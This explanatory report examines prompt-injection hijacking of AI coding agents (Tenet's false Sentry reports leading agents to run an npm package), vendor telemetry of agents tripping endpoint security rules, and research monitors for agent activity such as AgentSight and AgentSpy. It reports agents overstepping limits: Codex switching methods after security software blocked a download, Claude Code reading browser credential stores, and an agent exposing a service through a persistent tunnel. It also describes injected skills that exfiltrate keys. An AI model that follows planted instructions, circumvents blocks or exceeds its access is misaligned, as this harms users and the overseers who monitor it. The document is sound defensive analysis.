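Tenet found a usable Sentry key for each of the 2,388 organisations by looking through websites' code and using internet-wide search tools. Of these organisations, 71 run sites among the million most visited. Sentry tells its customers that these keys are safe to publish, so the figure mostly reflects customers following its advice. An organisation is at risk from this attack only if a developer there has also connected a coding agent to Sentry and lets it run commands, and Tenet's figure doesn't measure how many organisations meet that condition.

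In the August follow-up, far fewer Fortune 500 companies were found to have a potentially susceptible set-up than use the service involved. Infosecurity Magazine opened its report by saying that half of Fortune 500 companies were vulnerable, and later noted that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, another affected service. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Six is a minimum, but it compares with the roughly 210 Fortune 500 companies that use Cloudflare.

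The figure of more than 100 is better evidence, because it counts cases in which an agent ran the package. The package reported back to Tenet's server when it ran, and Tenet treated that as confirmation. The accounts differ on what was counted. Tenet refers to more than 100 agents, Infosecurity Magazine to real-world targets, and Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) to organisations. None of them gives the number of organisations that received a false report, so the success rate is unclear. If each success was at a different organisation, about 4% of the reports led to a run if all 2,388 organisations received one, but most did if only 120 received one.

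The 85% probably comes from a different exercise. Tenet couldn't distinguish a false report that no agent opened from one that an agent read and ignored, because neither would produce a message from the package. It could therefore calculate a rate only where it could watch the agents, and The Next Web attributes the 85% to controlled tests. The agents were Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but neither The Next Web nor Infosecurity Magazine gives the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent. If this reading is right, 85% is the chance that an agent follows a false report once it has read it, and an attacker who sends one to a random company would be much less likely to succeed.

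It is unclear whether the targets consented. Propelex describes them as consenting organisations. Tenet's post refers to "controlled testing" but also to hijacking agents "in the wild", and its *Webinar* notice promises "real findings from the wild". HEAL Security reports that the package's messages were labelled as a security scan for responsible disclosure, and such a label would be most useful to someone who hadn't been told about the test. The timing is also uncertain, since Tenet's post is dated 9 June but Hackread reports that the validation period ended on 17 June. If the organisations hadn't agreed, the result is better evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work, but Tenet got it by running code on other people's machines without permission.

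### Whether there was anything to detect

Tenet calls the attack an "Authorized Intent Chain", and its boldest claim is that existing security software can't detect it. In a passage that Hackread quotes, Tenet argues that security tools are built to catch unauthorised behaviour "and this attack contains none". The developer had connected Sentry, Sentry accepted the report in the normal way, and the agent had permission to run commands.

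This argument uses "authorised" in two senses. The operating system allowed every step because the developer's account had the necessary permissions. But the developer had asked only for a bug fix, and nobody at the company had agreed to run a stranger's package. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password is also authorised in the first sense, and defenders catch some of these intruders by what they do next. EDR flags behaviour rather than permissions, which is why rules from Sophos and Elastic have fired on agents doing harmless work for their users.

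Little evidence supports the claim that endpoint detection and response (EDR) software raised no alerts in Tenet's test. Pinggy, a software vendor, writes that Tenet ran the attack against real security products and that EDR raised no alert, but it doesn't name a product. At outside organisations, Tenet would have received the report its package sent back, but it probably couldn't see the security team's alerts.

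The package was also harmless. According to HEAL Security, it checked for environment variables, measured the size of some settings files and looked at the machine's network connections. VPN Central reports that Tenet collected limited metadata and did not steal secrets. An EDR product would arguably have been right to raise no alert about this, and the missing alert would be little evidence of how it would handle a package that copied the keys or opened a reverse shell. Tenet observed that agents ran its package and that the package could reach secrets, but it inferred that a thief could take those secrets unnoticed.

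A real theft would leave more traces. EDR would typically record the agent starting a shell, the shell starting npm's tool for running packages, and that tool starting a program new to the machine. Depending on the product, it might also record the program opening files containing cloud keys. Network monitoring would show a connection to a host the machine may never have contacted before. Many endpoint products also have rules that cover adding a login key or a scheduled job, which an attacker might do next. Tenet Security's own sales sheet advertises a product that relies on such traces, watching program starts, system calls and file operations in real time and flagging deviations.

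The claim is more accurate for the early steps, since the injection is invisible to the operating system and downloading a package from npm is routine for a coding agent. It is also fairly accurate for a quick theft. A program receives its environment variables when it starts, so it can read any keys stored there without opening a file. An attacker who wanted only those keys would leave few traces beyond a package download, a program start and one outgoing connection, and could have the keys before an analyst opened the first alert.

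## One week of agent alerts at Sophos

Tenet's package did little that endpoint software would normally block, so its test could not show what happens when an agent does something more conspicuous. Sophos analysts studied such cases using seven days of records from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. They identified the behavioural rules triggered by programs that Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and other coding agents had started. Sophos regards most of this activity as harmless, though it could not determine the purpose of every action.

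### What the percentages count

Some of Sophos's rules block an action, while others silently record it so that analysts can consider it alongside other events. Among the blocking rules that fired on processes started by agents, credential access made up 56.2% and execution, which means running code in ways that attackers do, made up 28.8%. Among the silent rules, evasion, or hiding from security software, made up 38.5%, and command and control, an intruder's communication with a machine they have taken over, made up 34.0%. Sophos attributes this to the ordinary behavior of agents, which contact outside hosts, start many programs and write commands in styles that attackers also use.

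These are shares of machines, not of alerts. A machine where an agent set off a rule once counts the same as one where it did so five hundred times, so the figures don't show how many alerts an analyst would have had to read. Sophos also gives no total for the machines affected, the machines running agents or the agents' sessions, so readers can't calculate how often agents set off the rules. The 56.2% would be the same whether one agent in ten touched stored passwords or one in ten thousand, so it doesn't mean that over half of all agents did. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) mentions more than 625,000 customer organisations, but that is the company's whole customer base, not the number that use agents.

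The blocking figures probably come from a small number of machines. Four rules produced all the credential alerts, with shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%. Counts of 20, 17, 6 and 4 machines, 47 in total, would give exactly those percentages. The published shares for the different tactics also fit a total of 73. Percentages from thousands of machines would rarely match such low totals by chance, so the data may well come from several dozen machines, or a few hundred at most. Sophos has not confirmed this inference, which is based on rounded figures.

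Sophos writes that the shift in what counts as normal is not large yet but that the trend is clear. However, it publishes only one week of data, which can't show a trend. It also doesn't say how often the same rules fired on machines without agents, which would show how much agents add to the usual noise. Sophos calls the analysis a first pass, and The Hacker News fairly describes it as a narrow window on one company's customers.

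### Three actions that looked like an intruder's

The most common credential alert fired when a program decrypted data that a web browser had stored. Google (2024) explains that Windows ties the protection of a browser's saved passwords and cookies to the user's login. This keeps out other users of the machine, but any program running under the user's own account can request the same decryption as the browser. The browser can't prevent that, so Google recommends an alert whenever another program makes that request. Cookies are as valuable to a thief as passwords because they keep a user logged in to a website. Sophos' *Active adversaries increasingly exploit stolen session cookies to bypass MFA* (2022) describes attackers using stolen cookies to get past the extra login step that many companies require.

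In Sophos's example, the decryption came from GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills for coding agents. A GStack skill that lets an agent operate a browser was running under Claude Code and used PowerShell, a Windows command shell, to decrypt the user's browser data. Sophos judges this almost certainly harmless, and the description of a related GStack skill supports that judgment. According to the copy in skills.sh's *Setup Browser Cookies* (2026), that related skill brings the user's logged-in sessions into the agent's browser for websites the user picks.

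So the purpose was fairly clear only to someone who knew what GStack was for. The alert was correct, since the browser's protected data did pass to another program. If the agent's browser is logged in to sites as the user and a web page hijacks the agent, the attacker can act as the user on those sites.

Another credential alert was harder to explain. Claude Code, running with its permission prompts off, closed the browser and ran a script that read the browser's credential store. It also listed the logins in Windows' credential manager. The script's file name suggests it decrypted a password. The developer may only have been recovering a forgotten password, though a thief might have taken the same steps. Sophos leaves the question open but says this activity would be enough to bring in an analyst.

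Detection rules for browser data were noisy before coding agents became common. *Access To Browser Credential Files By Uncommon Application* (frack113, 2022), a rule in a public collection, flags unusual programs that open browsers' credential files. frack113 warns that it "requires heavy baselining", meaning that defenders must first find out which programs on their own machines open these files legitimately.

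In Sophos's next example, Codex tried to download the installer for Python, a programming language, from Python's official website. It used a utility that comes with Windows, and Sophos's software blocked it. One second later Codex tried again, saving the file to a different place, and failed again. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations and, within three seconds, switched to another built-in utility, which a different rule blocked.

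The rules exist because an intruder usually needs more tools than the machine already has. MITRE's *Ingress Tool Transfer* describes how attackers download them using programs already on the system. These downloads are hard to judge on their own. *Ingress Tool Transfer*, a guide by the security company Red Canary, says that nearly every attack involves some tool transfer but that there are countless legitimate reasons for one. In Codex's case, the address strongly suggested that the download was legitimate, because installing Python from its official site is ordinary on a developer's machine.

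When a blocked program tries another method, analysts have tended to suspect a live attacker, because a simple malicious script stops when it fails. Sophos says harmless agents now routinely switch methods too. It gives only one example, but the agent's loop makes the behaviour likely, because the model may handle an error caused by security software like any other error. Codex's repeated attempts were harmless this time, but a company might still reasonably object to a program that keeps trying to get round its security software.

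Mistaking an agent for a live attacker can also disrupt a developer's work. When Sophos's Adaptive Attack Protection detects a person attacking a machine by hand, it steps up the machine's defences and blocks actions that are usually harmless. This feature accounted for 4.1% of the blocking figures. In every such case that Sophos examined, an agent had tried to run a program with a low reputation score, and none of the programs appeared malicious. Sophos doesn't report whether the agents' own behaviour had switched the feature on. The feature will probably keep blocking agents, because a program that an agent has just built has had no chance to earn a reputation.

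In the third example, Cursor tried to write a script into the Windows startup folder, and a rule against persistence blocked it. MITRE's *Boot or Logon Autostart Execution* explains that Windows runs anything in this folder with the user's permissions whenever the user logs in. An intruder can use it to get back in after a restart without breaking in again. MITRE groups the folder with Windows settings that have the same effect, and Nextron Systems' *Detecting the Most Popular MITRE Persistence Method* (2025) counted 54 known attacker groups in MITRE's data that used the folder or those settings.

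Sophos could not establish the purpose in this case. The file name suggested an application called EZConvert, but Sophos didn't have the script's contents. Perhaps the developer had built a small conversion tool and asked Cursor to make it start with the computer. Sophos says it would not expect a coding agent to write to this folder. That holds for most sessions, though the write would be expected if the developer had asked for it. The developer's request would probably have made the purpose clear. *AI Security 2026* recommends that companies treat the prompts sent to AI systems as one of their most important security logs, which would let analysts check what the developer asked for.

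### How often the alerts were attacks

Cases from Sophos's managed-response service, in which its analysts investigate alerts for customers, give some idea of how such alerts turn out. Sophos reviewed 86 AI-tagged cases from the year to June 2026. Of these, 34 were real attacks, 25 involved harmless developer tools, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally.

Few, if any, of the 34 cases involved a hijacked agent, so they don't show that an alert about a coding agent is more likely than not to be an attack. Sophos added four cases that it had found by other routes, and 30 of the resulting 38 involved fake AI software, in which people looking for Claude or a similar product installed malware that used its name. In the two cases closest to a hijacked agent, Sophos confirmed that malicious packages aimed at users of AI tools had run on customers' machines, but couldn't tell whether a person or an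 agent had installed them. For agents that developers were using legitimately, there were therefore 25 harmless cases and two possible compromises during the year.

Both numbers are probably too low. An analyst who immediately recognises a harmless agent may never open a case, and a hijacked agent whose commands resemble development work may not trigger a detection rule.

Attackers also run coding agents. *AI Security 2026* reports that in May 2026 Sophos found an attacker using about a dozen agents inside a customer's network to write malware and test it against security products. The attacker coordinated them through Cursor and later deployed ransomware. An analyst would have been wrong to treat Cursor's presence as a sign of harmless development.

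### Exempting the agent or tuning the rule

The conventional rules that fired on these agents should also fire on a hijacked one that decrypts browser data or writes to the startup folder. But defenders may tire of the harmless alerts and exempt the agent, and Sophos's own research suggests it might not take many. In a two-week sample described in *AI Security 2026*, Sophos's systems reduced 11.8 trillion events to an average of fewer than 50 serious alerts per organisation. A few developers whose agents set off a credential alert every day could double that number. The problem grows with the number of agents, as Uber found with its own monitor.

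An exclusion can switch off more than the alert that prompted it. Microsoft warns in the *Exclusions overview* of its Defender manual that an exclusion "creates a protection gap". On any operating system, excluding a program stops Defender's network protection from inspecting that program's traffic. On a Mac, the exclusion also covers every file the program opens. On Linux, a "global" exclusion also stops endpoint detection alerts. Microsoft advises defenders to find the cause of an unwanted alert before they exclude anything, and to consider suppressing that one alert on a single device instead.

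Tracing an alert to a coding agent is less reassuring than tracing it to a backup tool, because an attacker may have written part of the agent's next prompt. Anyone who controls the agent also gains its exemptions. In the Nx attack, the malware started the victims' own agents and had them search for secrets, so an exemption for everything an agent does would have covered that search.

Sophos separates rules that need adjusting from rules that should keep firing. The clearest example of the first kind is a rule, more than five years old, that looks for PowerShell commands with a particular style of text formatting, which attackers adopted as a mild disguise. Agents now write commands in a similar style for harmless reasons, and Sophos has already adjusted the rule to reduce false alarms. It would leave unchanged the rules against decrypting browser credentials, listing stored logins, writing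 to startup folders and trying one built-in download tool after another, because these actions are risky in themselves, whoever starts them.

The Hacker News presents Sophos's advice differently. It says defenders can usually narrow the rules that fire when an agent retries a download, a behaviour Sophos would keep flagging. It suggests basing the exception on the agent's place in the process ancestry, the folder it works in or the reputation of the download's source. Sophos's analysis includes none of these conditions, and ancestry can't distinguish a hijacked agent from a harmless one. The folder and reputation conditions are better but would not have stopped the attacks in the June tests, because Hall and Engelbrecht's malicious script was inside the project folder and Tenet's package came from npm, which developers use every day.

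Defenders can also reduce the alerts by restricting the agents. The Hacker News recommends using central settings to stop Claude Code from running without permission prompts. Microsoft suggests searching for agents that approve their own actions under accounts with access to source code or live systems. Neither step would prevent the GStack alert if the developer wants the agent to use their logged-in sessions. A company could allow the skill for developers who need it and keep the rule everywhere else. However, an attacker who hijacked the agent on one of those developers' machines could also use the skill.

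## One developer's Mac, investigated by Elastic

Sophos's figures show which rules fired across many machines, but not how the alerts on one machine fit together. Elastic's *Living off the coding agent* follows one developer's Mac from 20 to 23 July 2026. By the last day, programs running under Claude Code had exposed a service on the laptop to the internet and set it up to stay exposed. Elastic had records of most of the steps but couldn't tell whether the developer wanted this.

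### Four days of alerts

Elastic's analysts came across the Mac on 23 July through two separate searches. One started from a domain with a poor reputation that a program running under the agent had contacted. The other started from a cluster of alerts, including one about persistence. The analysts then found that the machine had been setting off alerts since 20 July.

That day, the endpoint software labeled a VPN program malicious, and it later labeled another one malicious too. Companies commonly use VPN programs to give staff a private connection to their networks, and Elastic warns that a "malicious" label on a commercial one may be noise. Other alerts that day were for programs gathering information about the system.

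On 21 July a script in a temporary folder contacted an analytics service. Its requests appear to have fetched data, not sent it. Elastic traces the script to a shell but doesn't mention an agent starting that shell, so the developer may have run the script by hand. The same day, a general-purpose utility wrote to the file where Claude Code keeps project notes between sessions. The agent may have been updating its own notes through a shell command. Elastic doesn't report what was written.

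On 22 July the number of programs the agent started rose sharply. Many such programs are routine, like the ones an agent uses to check which source files have changed. Others only look alarming, such as a command that printed Claude Code's own login token from the Mac's password store. Claude Code's documentation describes this behaviour.

The main events happened on 23 July, in sessions where Claude Code ran with its permission prompts off. A shell running under the agent repeatedly requested the login page at a temporary public address until the page responded. It then logged in with a username and password and retrieved a spending summary. There was also a similar request for advertising figures.

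The address belonged to a free tunnel service. A tunnel program on a laptop opens an outgoing connection to such a service, which publishes a web address and sends visitors' requests back through that connection. This lets people elsewhere reach a program on the laptop even though the firewall still blocks incoming connections. The session started a tunnel program made by Cloudflare, and the endpoint software flagged another, called ngrok, in the project's folder.

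Finally, the session installed several LaunchAgents, settings files that tell macOS to start a program when the user logs in. Elastic's *Persistence via Suspicious Launch Agent or Launch Daemon* describes them as essential for legitimate software and heavily abused by malware. Judging by their names, some of these kept a server and its tunnels running. Another was a watchdog that ran every sixty seconds. The session also checked that the public login page still responded. These files meant the tunnel could come back after a restart without any action by the developer or the agent.

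| Stage | What fired |
|---|---|
| 20 July: VPN and tunnel software appears | Malicious-file alerts, and alerts about programs exploring the system |
| 21 July: a script contacts an analytics service | Suspicious Python Script Execution and Network Connection |
| 22 July: the agent starts many more programs | GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution |
| 23 July: login at a temporary public address | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain |
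| 23 July: a local service goes online | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service, and a malicious-file alert for ngrok |
| 23 July: LaunchAgents keep it online | Persistence via GenAI Tool |
| 23 July: a search for related running programs | Process Discovery via Built-In Applications |

At least one alert fired at every stage, but each rule covered only one kind of event. The network rules checked destinations, the malicious-file alerts covered program files, and the persistence rule covered the LaunchAgents. None of them could detect that a session had put a local service online, logged in to what was probably the same service, and then made the arrangement permanent. That sequence makes the case serious, although most of the individual steps are common on a developer's laptop.

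Elastic's rule for AI tools, *GenAI Process Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain*, probably would not have detected the connections. It checks the name of the program that makes a connection against a list of AI tools, but on the Mac, ordinary utilities made the connections, several steps below Claude Code in the process tree.

### Joining ancestry to outcomes

Elastic gives two kinds of record different priorities. A record that an agent started a program is what Elastic calls a building block, which shows an analyst the timing and process ancestry but doesn't need attention by itself. Alerts about outcomes, such as an exposed password, a tunnel or a new LaunchAgent, stay at high priority whichever program is responsible.

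A coding agent among a process's ancestors can even be a reason to raise an alert's priority. Elastic's general rule for new LaunchAgents, *Launch Service Creation and Immediate Loading*, has low severity and lists trusted applications as a source of false alarms. But Elastic wants analysts to treat a LaunchAgent that keeps a tunnel open under a coding agent as a high-severity event.

Cases on other machines also support keeping these alerts. In one, a Cursor session tried to extract decrypted entries from the Mac's password store, looking for logins to a project-management service and to tools connected through MCP. The endpoint software blocked it. In another, Claude Code, again with its prompts off, downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection and tried to bypass macOS's checks on downloaded software. Elastic doesn't establish who wanted either action, but most companies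 would want to know about both.

To rebuild a session, an analyst can start from an outcome alert and trace the process's ancestry up to an agent. Elastic's software gives every running program its own identifier, so the analyst can tell one run of Claude Code from another. Searching for other processes with that run's identifier in their ancestry then finds the shells, the logins and the tunnel program, which the analyst can sort by time.

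Process ancestry doesn't connect every alert to the Claude Code session. macOS starts whatever program a LaunchAgent names, so once the LaunchAgent files were in place, the programs they started no longer ran under Claude Code. The earliest ngrok alerts came from under a shell, and later ones from under the macOS program that runs LaunchAgents. To connect the later alerts to the session, an analyst has to notice that the agent installed the LaunchAgent files. The VPN alerts of 20 July are linked to the session only because they came from the same machine.

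Elastic has a rule that automates part of this work by looking for AI tools among the parent processes behind an alert. The February 2026 version fired on a single alert and gave the result Elastic's highest severity. By late November, Elastic (2026) had tightened the rule, which now fires only if at least two different detections occur under the same agent process. It runs every five minutes and checks the previous nine minutes.

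The higher threshold should spare analysts many harmless alerts from builds and package installations that trip only one rule. But a hijacked agent that steals a key and stops there may also trip only one rule, and so be missed. An attack with long gaps between its steps could also go undetected, because the rule doesn't compare activity from one day to the next.

The November rule would probably not have linked the alerts in the Mac case either. It excludes nine detections, including Persistence via GenAI Tool, perhaps because that detection's alerts already name an agent. It also counts only alerts from the endpoint software, which excludes those from the two network rules because they work on centrally collected logs. Of the main alerts on 23 July, that leaves the one for ngrok, and Elastic doesn't say whether the shell it came from was running under Claude Code. Other endpoint alerts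 from the same few minutes could have brought the count up to the number the rule requires. Otherwise an analyst would have had to link the alerts by hand, as Elastic's did.

### A dashboard or a way in

Elastic leaves open two explanations. In the harmless one, the developer had built a small web dashboard of advertising costs and wanted to view it from another device. Claude Code opened a tunnel, logged in to check the page worked, and made sure everything would start again after a reboot. The LaunchAgents' shared naming fits this explanation, since it makes them look like parts of one application. The search for running programs also fits, since it seems to have been for related services rather than security software.

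In the other explanation, someone used the agent without permission to gain lasting access to the laptop or a business account. The same tunnel would let an outsider in, and the LaunchAgents would keep the tunnel open.

Several details are weaker evidence of an attack than they seem. Malware often contacts its controller repeatedly until it gets an answer, but any script that waits for a server to start also sends repeated requests. The status messages contained the Russian word for "check", which indicates little beyond the language someone used. The tunnel services have a poor reputation because criminals use them, but many developers use them too. Elastic also describes the password as sent in plain text, but the addresses it published use encrypted connections. The password was more clearly exposed in the recorded command, where anyone with access to the endpoint logs could read it.

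The harmless explanation fits the details somewhat better. An intruder who could already run commands on the Mac could have taken data less conspicuously than by building and maintaining a dashboard. But Elastic's account doesn't rule out an intruder, and four more pieces of evidence would help decide between the two explanations.

Elastic doesn't say what the developer asked the agent to do. It quotes no prompts and doesn't report a conversation with the developer. Niemi, writing for Elastic, says Claude Code can export the user's prompts to a company's monitoring system and record whether the user or an automatic setting approved each tool call. A prompt such as "put my dashboard online" would make the harmless explanation much more likely, though an attacker who started the agent could have typed the same words. If the prompt was about something else, planted text might have redirected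 the agent, and an analyst would need to see what the agent had read. The exported tool-call record Niemi describes doesn't show that. It gives the tool's name, the call's duration and whether it succeeded.

It is also unclear where the public address led. If it led back to the same Mac, the agent was testing a service it had just put online, but if it led to another computer, the agent was using a password on somebody else's service. Elastic didn't capture the tunnel program's startup settings and prints a typical set instead, so its account doesn't establish which local service the tunnel exposed.

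Who visited the dashboard would matter too. Its access log, or the tunnel company's, might show connections only from the developer's phone and a colleague's office, or it might show a stranger downloading everything. The remaining question is whether the developer had the right to publish the figures, since an employee can put company data online in good faith and still break the rules.

It makes sense for a company to close the tunnel and change the password before it has all this evidence, because under either explanation a service on an employee's laptop had a public address and its password was in a log. The missing evidence would determine whether the company also has to search the rest of its network for an intruder.

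### Programs that no list names

Elastic's joining rule depends on knowing that a program is a coding agent, which was clear for Claude Code on the Mac. The rule mostly recognises agents from a fixed list of program names. The entry for "gemini-cli" may not match what the operating system records, because Gemini CLI runs inside a shared interpreter. OpenClaw, a personal agent, has the same problem, so Elastic looks for its name in the command that launched the interpreter. Neither method covers a script that a developer writes to call a model and run commands, because Elastic has no known name to look for.

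In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to find such agents on Windows computers. They studied unapproved use of agents, mostly by employees who mean no harm, rather than attacks. But an unknown agent is a problem for an ancestry rule no matter who installed it. If the agent sets off an alert, the analyst sees only that an interpreter started a shell.

Canale and Soulis argue that a detector can't recognise agents by behaviour alone, even though agents typically keep a connection to a remote service and run commands. They call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but differ in the names of the software or of the services it contacts. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both twins the same way. If one is an agent and the other is an automation script that talks to a package registry, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false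 alarm about the script. The argument is weaker against detectors that use finer detail, such as the rhythm of a model's replies, because real scripts may not match agents so exactly. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this but don't test it.

Their own program, Agent Detector, combines several weak signals. Once an hour it reads the list of running programs, their connections, the installed software, the agents' settings files and Windows' history of what has run. It compares these with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services. It reports a probable agent with medium confidence when a program connects to a model service and also has a shell among its child or grandchild processes. The connection suggests AI use and the shell suggests automation, but neither is enough alone, because plain chat programs also connect to model services and build tools also start shells. Agent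 Detector reserves high confidence for firmer identification, such as a verified signature from the maker or a known installation folder. It shows the user a notice about the company's AI policy, but doesn't read prompts or block anything.

Recognising a model service is the hard part, because many providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites. Windows briefly stores the names it has looked up and the addresses it received, and Agent Detector uses these records to link a connection to a provider. Connections to Anthropic's models are easier to recognise because Anthropic publishes address ranges reserved for its own service.

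Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with twelve artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which behaved like the agents. The agents were scripts that contacted services and in most cases sent harmless commands to a shell, but they did no real work with a model. One simple behavioural rule found nine of the agents and another found ten. Each also flagged four harmless workloads, the three that behaved like agents and a package installation. A detector that looked only for known program names found no agents, because none had a product name. Agent Detector found all twelve in most of five runs and flagged nothing harmless. With administrator rights it found eleven.

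A company should expect worse results than these. An earlier version of the program wrongly flagged one harmless workload, and the next version missed four agents whose providers share addresses. Canale and Soulis corrected the program and reran the same tests, so those five cases no longer test it on anything new. The scans also began within seconds of each agent's start, when the name lookups were fresh. With only twelve agents, even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

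In separate tests, Canale and Soulis kept twelve connections to providers with shared addresses open for six minutes. After 295 seconds, Agent Detector could no longer attribute any of them. It could attribute a connection to OpenAI for 55 seconds in one attempt, ten seconds in another and not at all in a third. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that opens one such connection and keeps it open. Another artificial agent connected to Anthropic's service only intermittently, and it appeared in 15 of 40 scans run at random times.

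Agent Detector missed three other agents in every run. One ran for only five seconds and exited before the scan. One reached its model through an intermediate server that the catalogue didn't list. One ran in a Linux system inside Windows, and its programs and connections couldn't be seen from the Windows side. Canale and Soulis suggest that software that records events continuously could catch the short-lived agent, using a rule that flags any program that looks up a model service's name and then starts a shell. EDR products already record much of the data this rule needs, and the rule could identify unlisted agents for an ancestry rule like Elastic's. Nobody has yet tested the rule against ordinary developers' work, and it would still miss an agent whose model service it didn't recognise.

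## Recording agents at the operating system with AgentSight and AgentSpy

Agent Detector missed short-lived agents because it checked the machine only once an hour. Two research tools, AgentSight (August 2025) and AgentSpy (October 2026), record system calls for as long as an agent runs. AgentSight links the system calls to the messages between the agent and its model, and a second language model judges whether anything went wrong. AgentSpy's security check compares each system call with fixed rules and does not use the messages.

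### What happens inside one tool call

One entry in the session record can cover dozens of system calls, as in the reference check described earlier, because the harness receives only what a command's programs print. If a script copies a file and prints nothing, the record shows a successful command. The system calls would still show the copying, because every program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file.

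Bühler and colleagues, who built AgentSpy, illustrate the difference with a tampered skill. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with helper scripts, for one kind of task. The agent sees a short description of each skill when it starts and loads the full instructions when a task seems to match. The example skill explains how to check a bibliography for invented references. An attacker has added a line to its checklist telling the agent to run one of the skill's scripts before reporting back. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then runs the requested check.

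The attacker's text reaches the agent through an installed skill, and the script uses the account's normal permission to read its own keys. The developer gets the checked bibliography, and the session record shows one tool call that finished without an error. The system calls, however, show a transfer program opening a private key and then connecting to an unfamiliar host.

If the agent had read the script before running it, the session record would have included the script's text as output. The system calls show that one program opened the key and contacted the host, but not what it sent, so an analyst has to infer the theft from those two events.

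### How AgentSight links messages to system calls

AgentSight relies on eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that lets an administrator attach small programs, called probes, to chosen events such as the opening of a file. The kernel runs the probe each time the event occurs, and the probe can record the details and pass them on. A faulty program inside the kernel could crash the whole machine, so the kernel checks every probe before loading it. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent-Warden* that the kernel rejects a probe unless it can establish, among other things, that the probe's steps are bounded and its memory accesses are valid. They add that eBPF is not an absolute security boundary, because a defender still has to trust the kernel and the privileged program that loads the probes.

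AgentSight uses one group of probes to collect the conversation between the agent and its model. The conversation is encrypted on the network, so these probes attach to the functions that the agent calls to encrypt and decrypt it. They copy outgoing text just before encryption and incoming text just after decryption. This requires no support from the agent and no change to its code.

Another group of probes records program starts, opened files and network connections. A busy computer produces many of these events, so AgentSight tracks which processes descend from the agent and, inside the kernel, discards events from all others.

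AgentSight then uses three clues to connect the conversation to the events:

- Process ancestry shows that a program descends from the agent.
- Timing links an action to a model reply that came just before it, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching arguments link a reply to a system call that contains the same file name, web address or command.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the model replies with a command that names the test file. A fraction of a second later, a shell running under the agent starts a program that opens that file. Because the parent process, timing and file name all match, AgentSight links the file access to the model's reply.

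The links are less certain when a command runs for several minutes, or when a script computes a file name that never appeared in the reply. Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues together definitively establish cause. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) rightly caution in *AgentLoupe* that similar text can suggest, but can't prove, that a reply and a system call concern the same file.

Finally, AgentSight writes the linked events into a log and gives it to the second language model, which is instructed to act as a security analyst and returns a plain-language explanation and a confidence score. The model works separately from the agent, so the agent may have finished the action by the time a warning appears.

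### One injection test and a small slowdown

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a single indirect prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a program whose introductory file sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed the instructions, reading a system file that lists the machine's user accounts and sending it to an outside server as if this were a step in the build.

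AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the agent's visit to the page to the final transmission, and merged them into 37. The judging model gave the session a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal. The model could compare the two because the log included the goal, which is missing from Elastic's account of the Mac.

Cutting the log from 521 events to 37 made it about fourteen times shorter, which saves time when a person reviews it and money when a model does. The reduction doesn't measure accuracy. The test contained one attack and no harmless sessions, so a judge that called every session an attack would have passed. The other two case studies don't test attack detection, since one concerns an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and the other a team of six agents that delayed one another. Zheng and colleagues therefore can't report a detection rate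 or a false-alarm rate.

The AgentSight paper reports the slowdown on three everyday tasks with Claude Code. Running AgentSight increased the time taken by 3.4% for getting to know a project, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. The average is 2.9%, which the paper's summary gives as less than 3%. Each figure comes from only three runs with AgentSight and three without, and the 4.9% amounts to about one second.

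Bao and colleagues repeated the measurement with a newer version of Claude Code, similar tasks and five runs. They found slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. They built a competing tool and had no incentive to understate AgentSight's slowdown, so it is probably small, even if the figures for single tasks are unreliable. Both sets of figures probably exclude the second model's work, which happens separately and has its own overhead.

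### Actions that continue after the agent exits

Bao and colleagues mainly criticize AgentSight for following only the agent's own processes. In their example, a hijacked agent creates a scheduled job and exits. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler starts the job, which opens a connection to the attacker. AgentSight could record the agent writing the job's files but would miss what the job did, because the scheduler doesn't descend from the agent and an hour is far longer than AgentSight's time window. The LaunchAgents on the Mac that Elastic investigated were separated from the agent in the same way.

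Bao and colleagues propose AgentLoupe, a tool that gives each exchange with the model a label inside the kernel. A process passes the label to the programs it starts and the files it writes, and any program that later opens one of those files receives the label too. In one demonstration, AgentLoupe traced the scheduled job back to the request that created it. In another, it traced a command in one session to an instruction file that an earlier session had altered.

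Agent-Warden follows similar paths through processes and files but doesn't collect the model's messages, so it can show what an agent's files led to but not what anyone had asked for.

If every program that reads a labelled file also becomes labelled, a monitor may attribute unrelated activity to the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the labels are wrong. The extra tracking also takes time. AgentLoupe slowed the three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, and Cui and colleagues report a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5% for Agent-Warden on their own workloads.

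### AgentSpy's fixed rules

Bühler and colleagues instead designed AgentSpy's security check to examine a skill before anyone relies on it. AgentSpy gives an agent the skill and a task that calls for it, and runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Each run begins from the same state. Falco, an open-source monitor that can also use eBPF, records the system calls. Recording starts after the set-up and stops before AgentSpy copies out the results, so neither step counts as the agent's behaviour.

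Because AgentSpy's virtual machine is isolated, the tampered skill's script can run to the end there, and each step that breaks a rule raises an alert. On a developer's machine, a sandbox would ideally block the script at its first forbidden step, so an auditor would never learn what the later steps were.

The rules fall into four classes. They forbid an agent, and every program it starts, to:

- read credentials and other secrets
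- change or delete files outside the project folder
- run programs from untrusted locations or gain higher privileges
- contact hosts that are not on the task's list of trusted ones.

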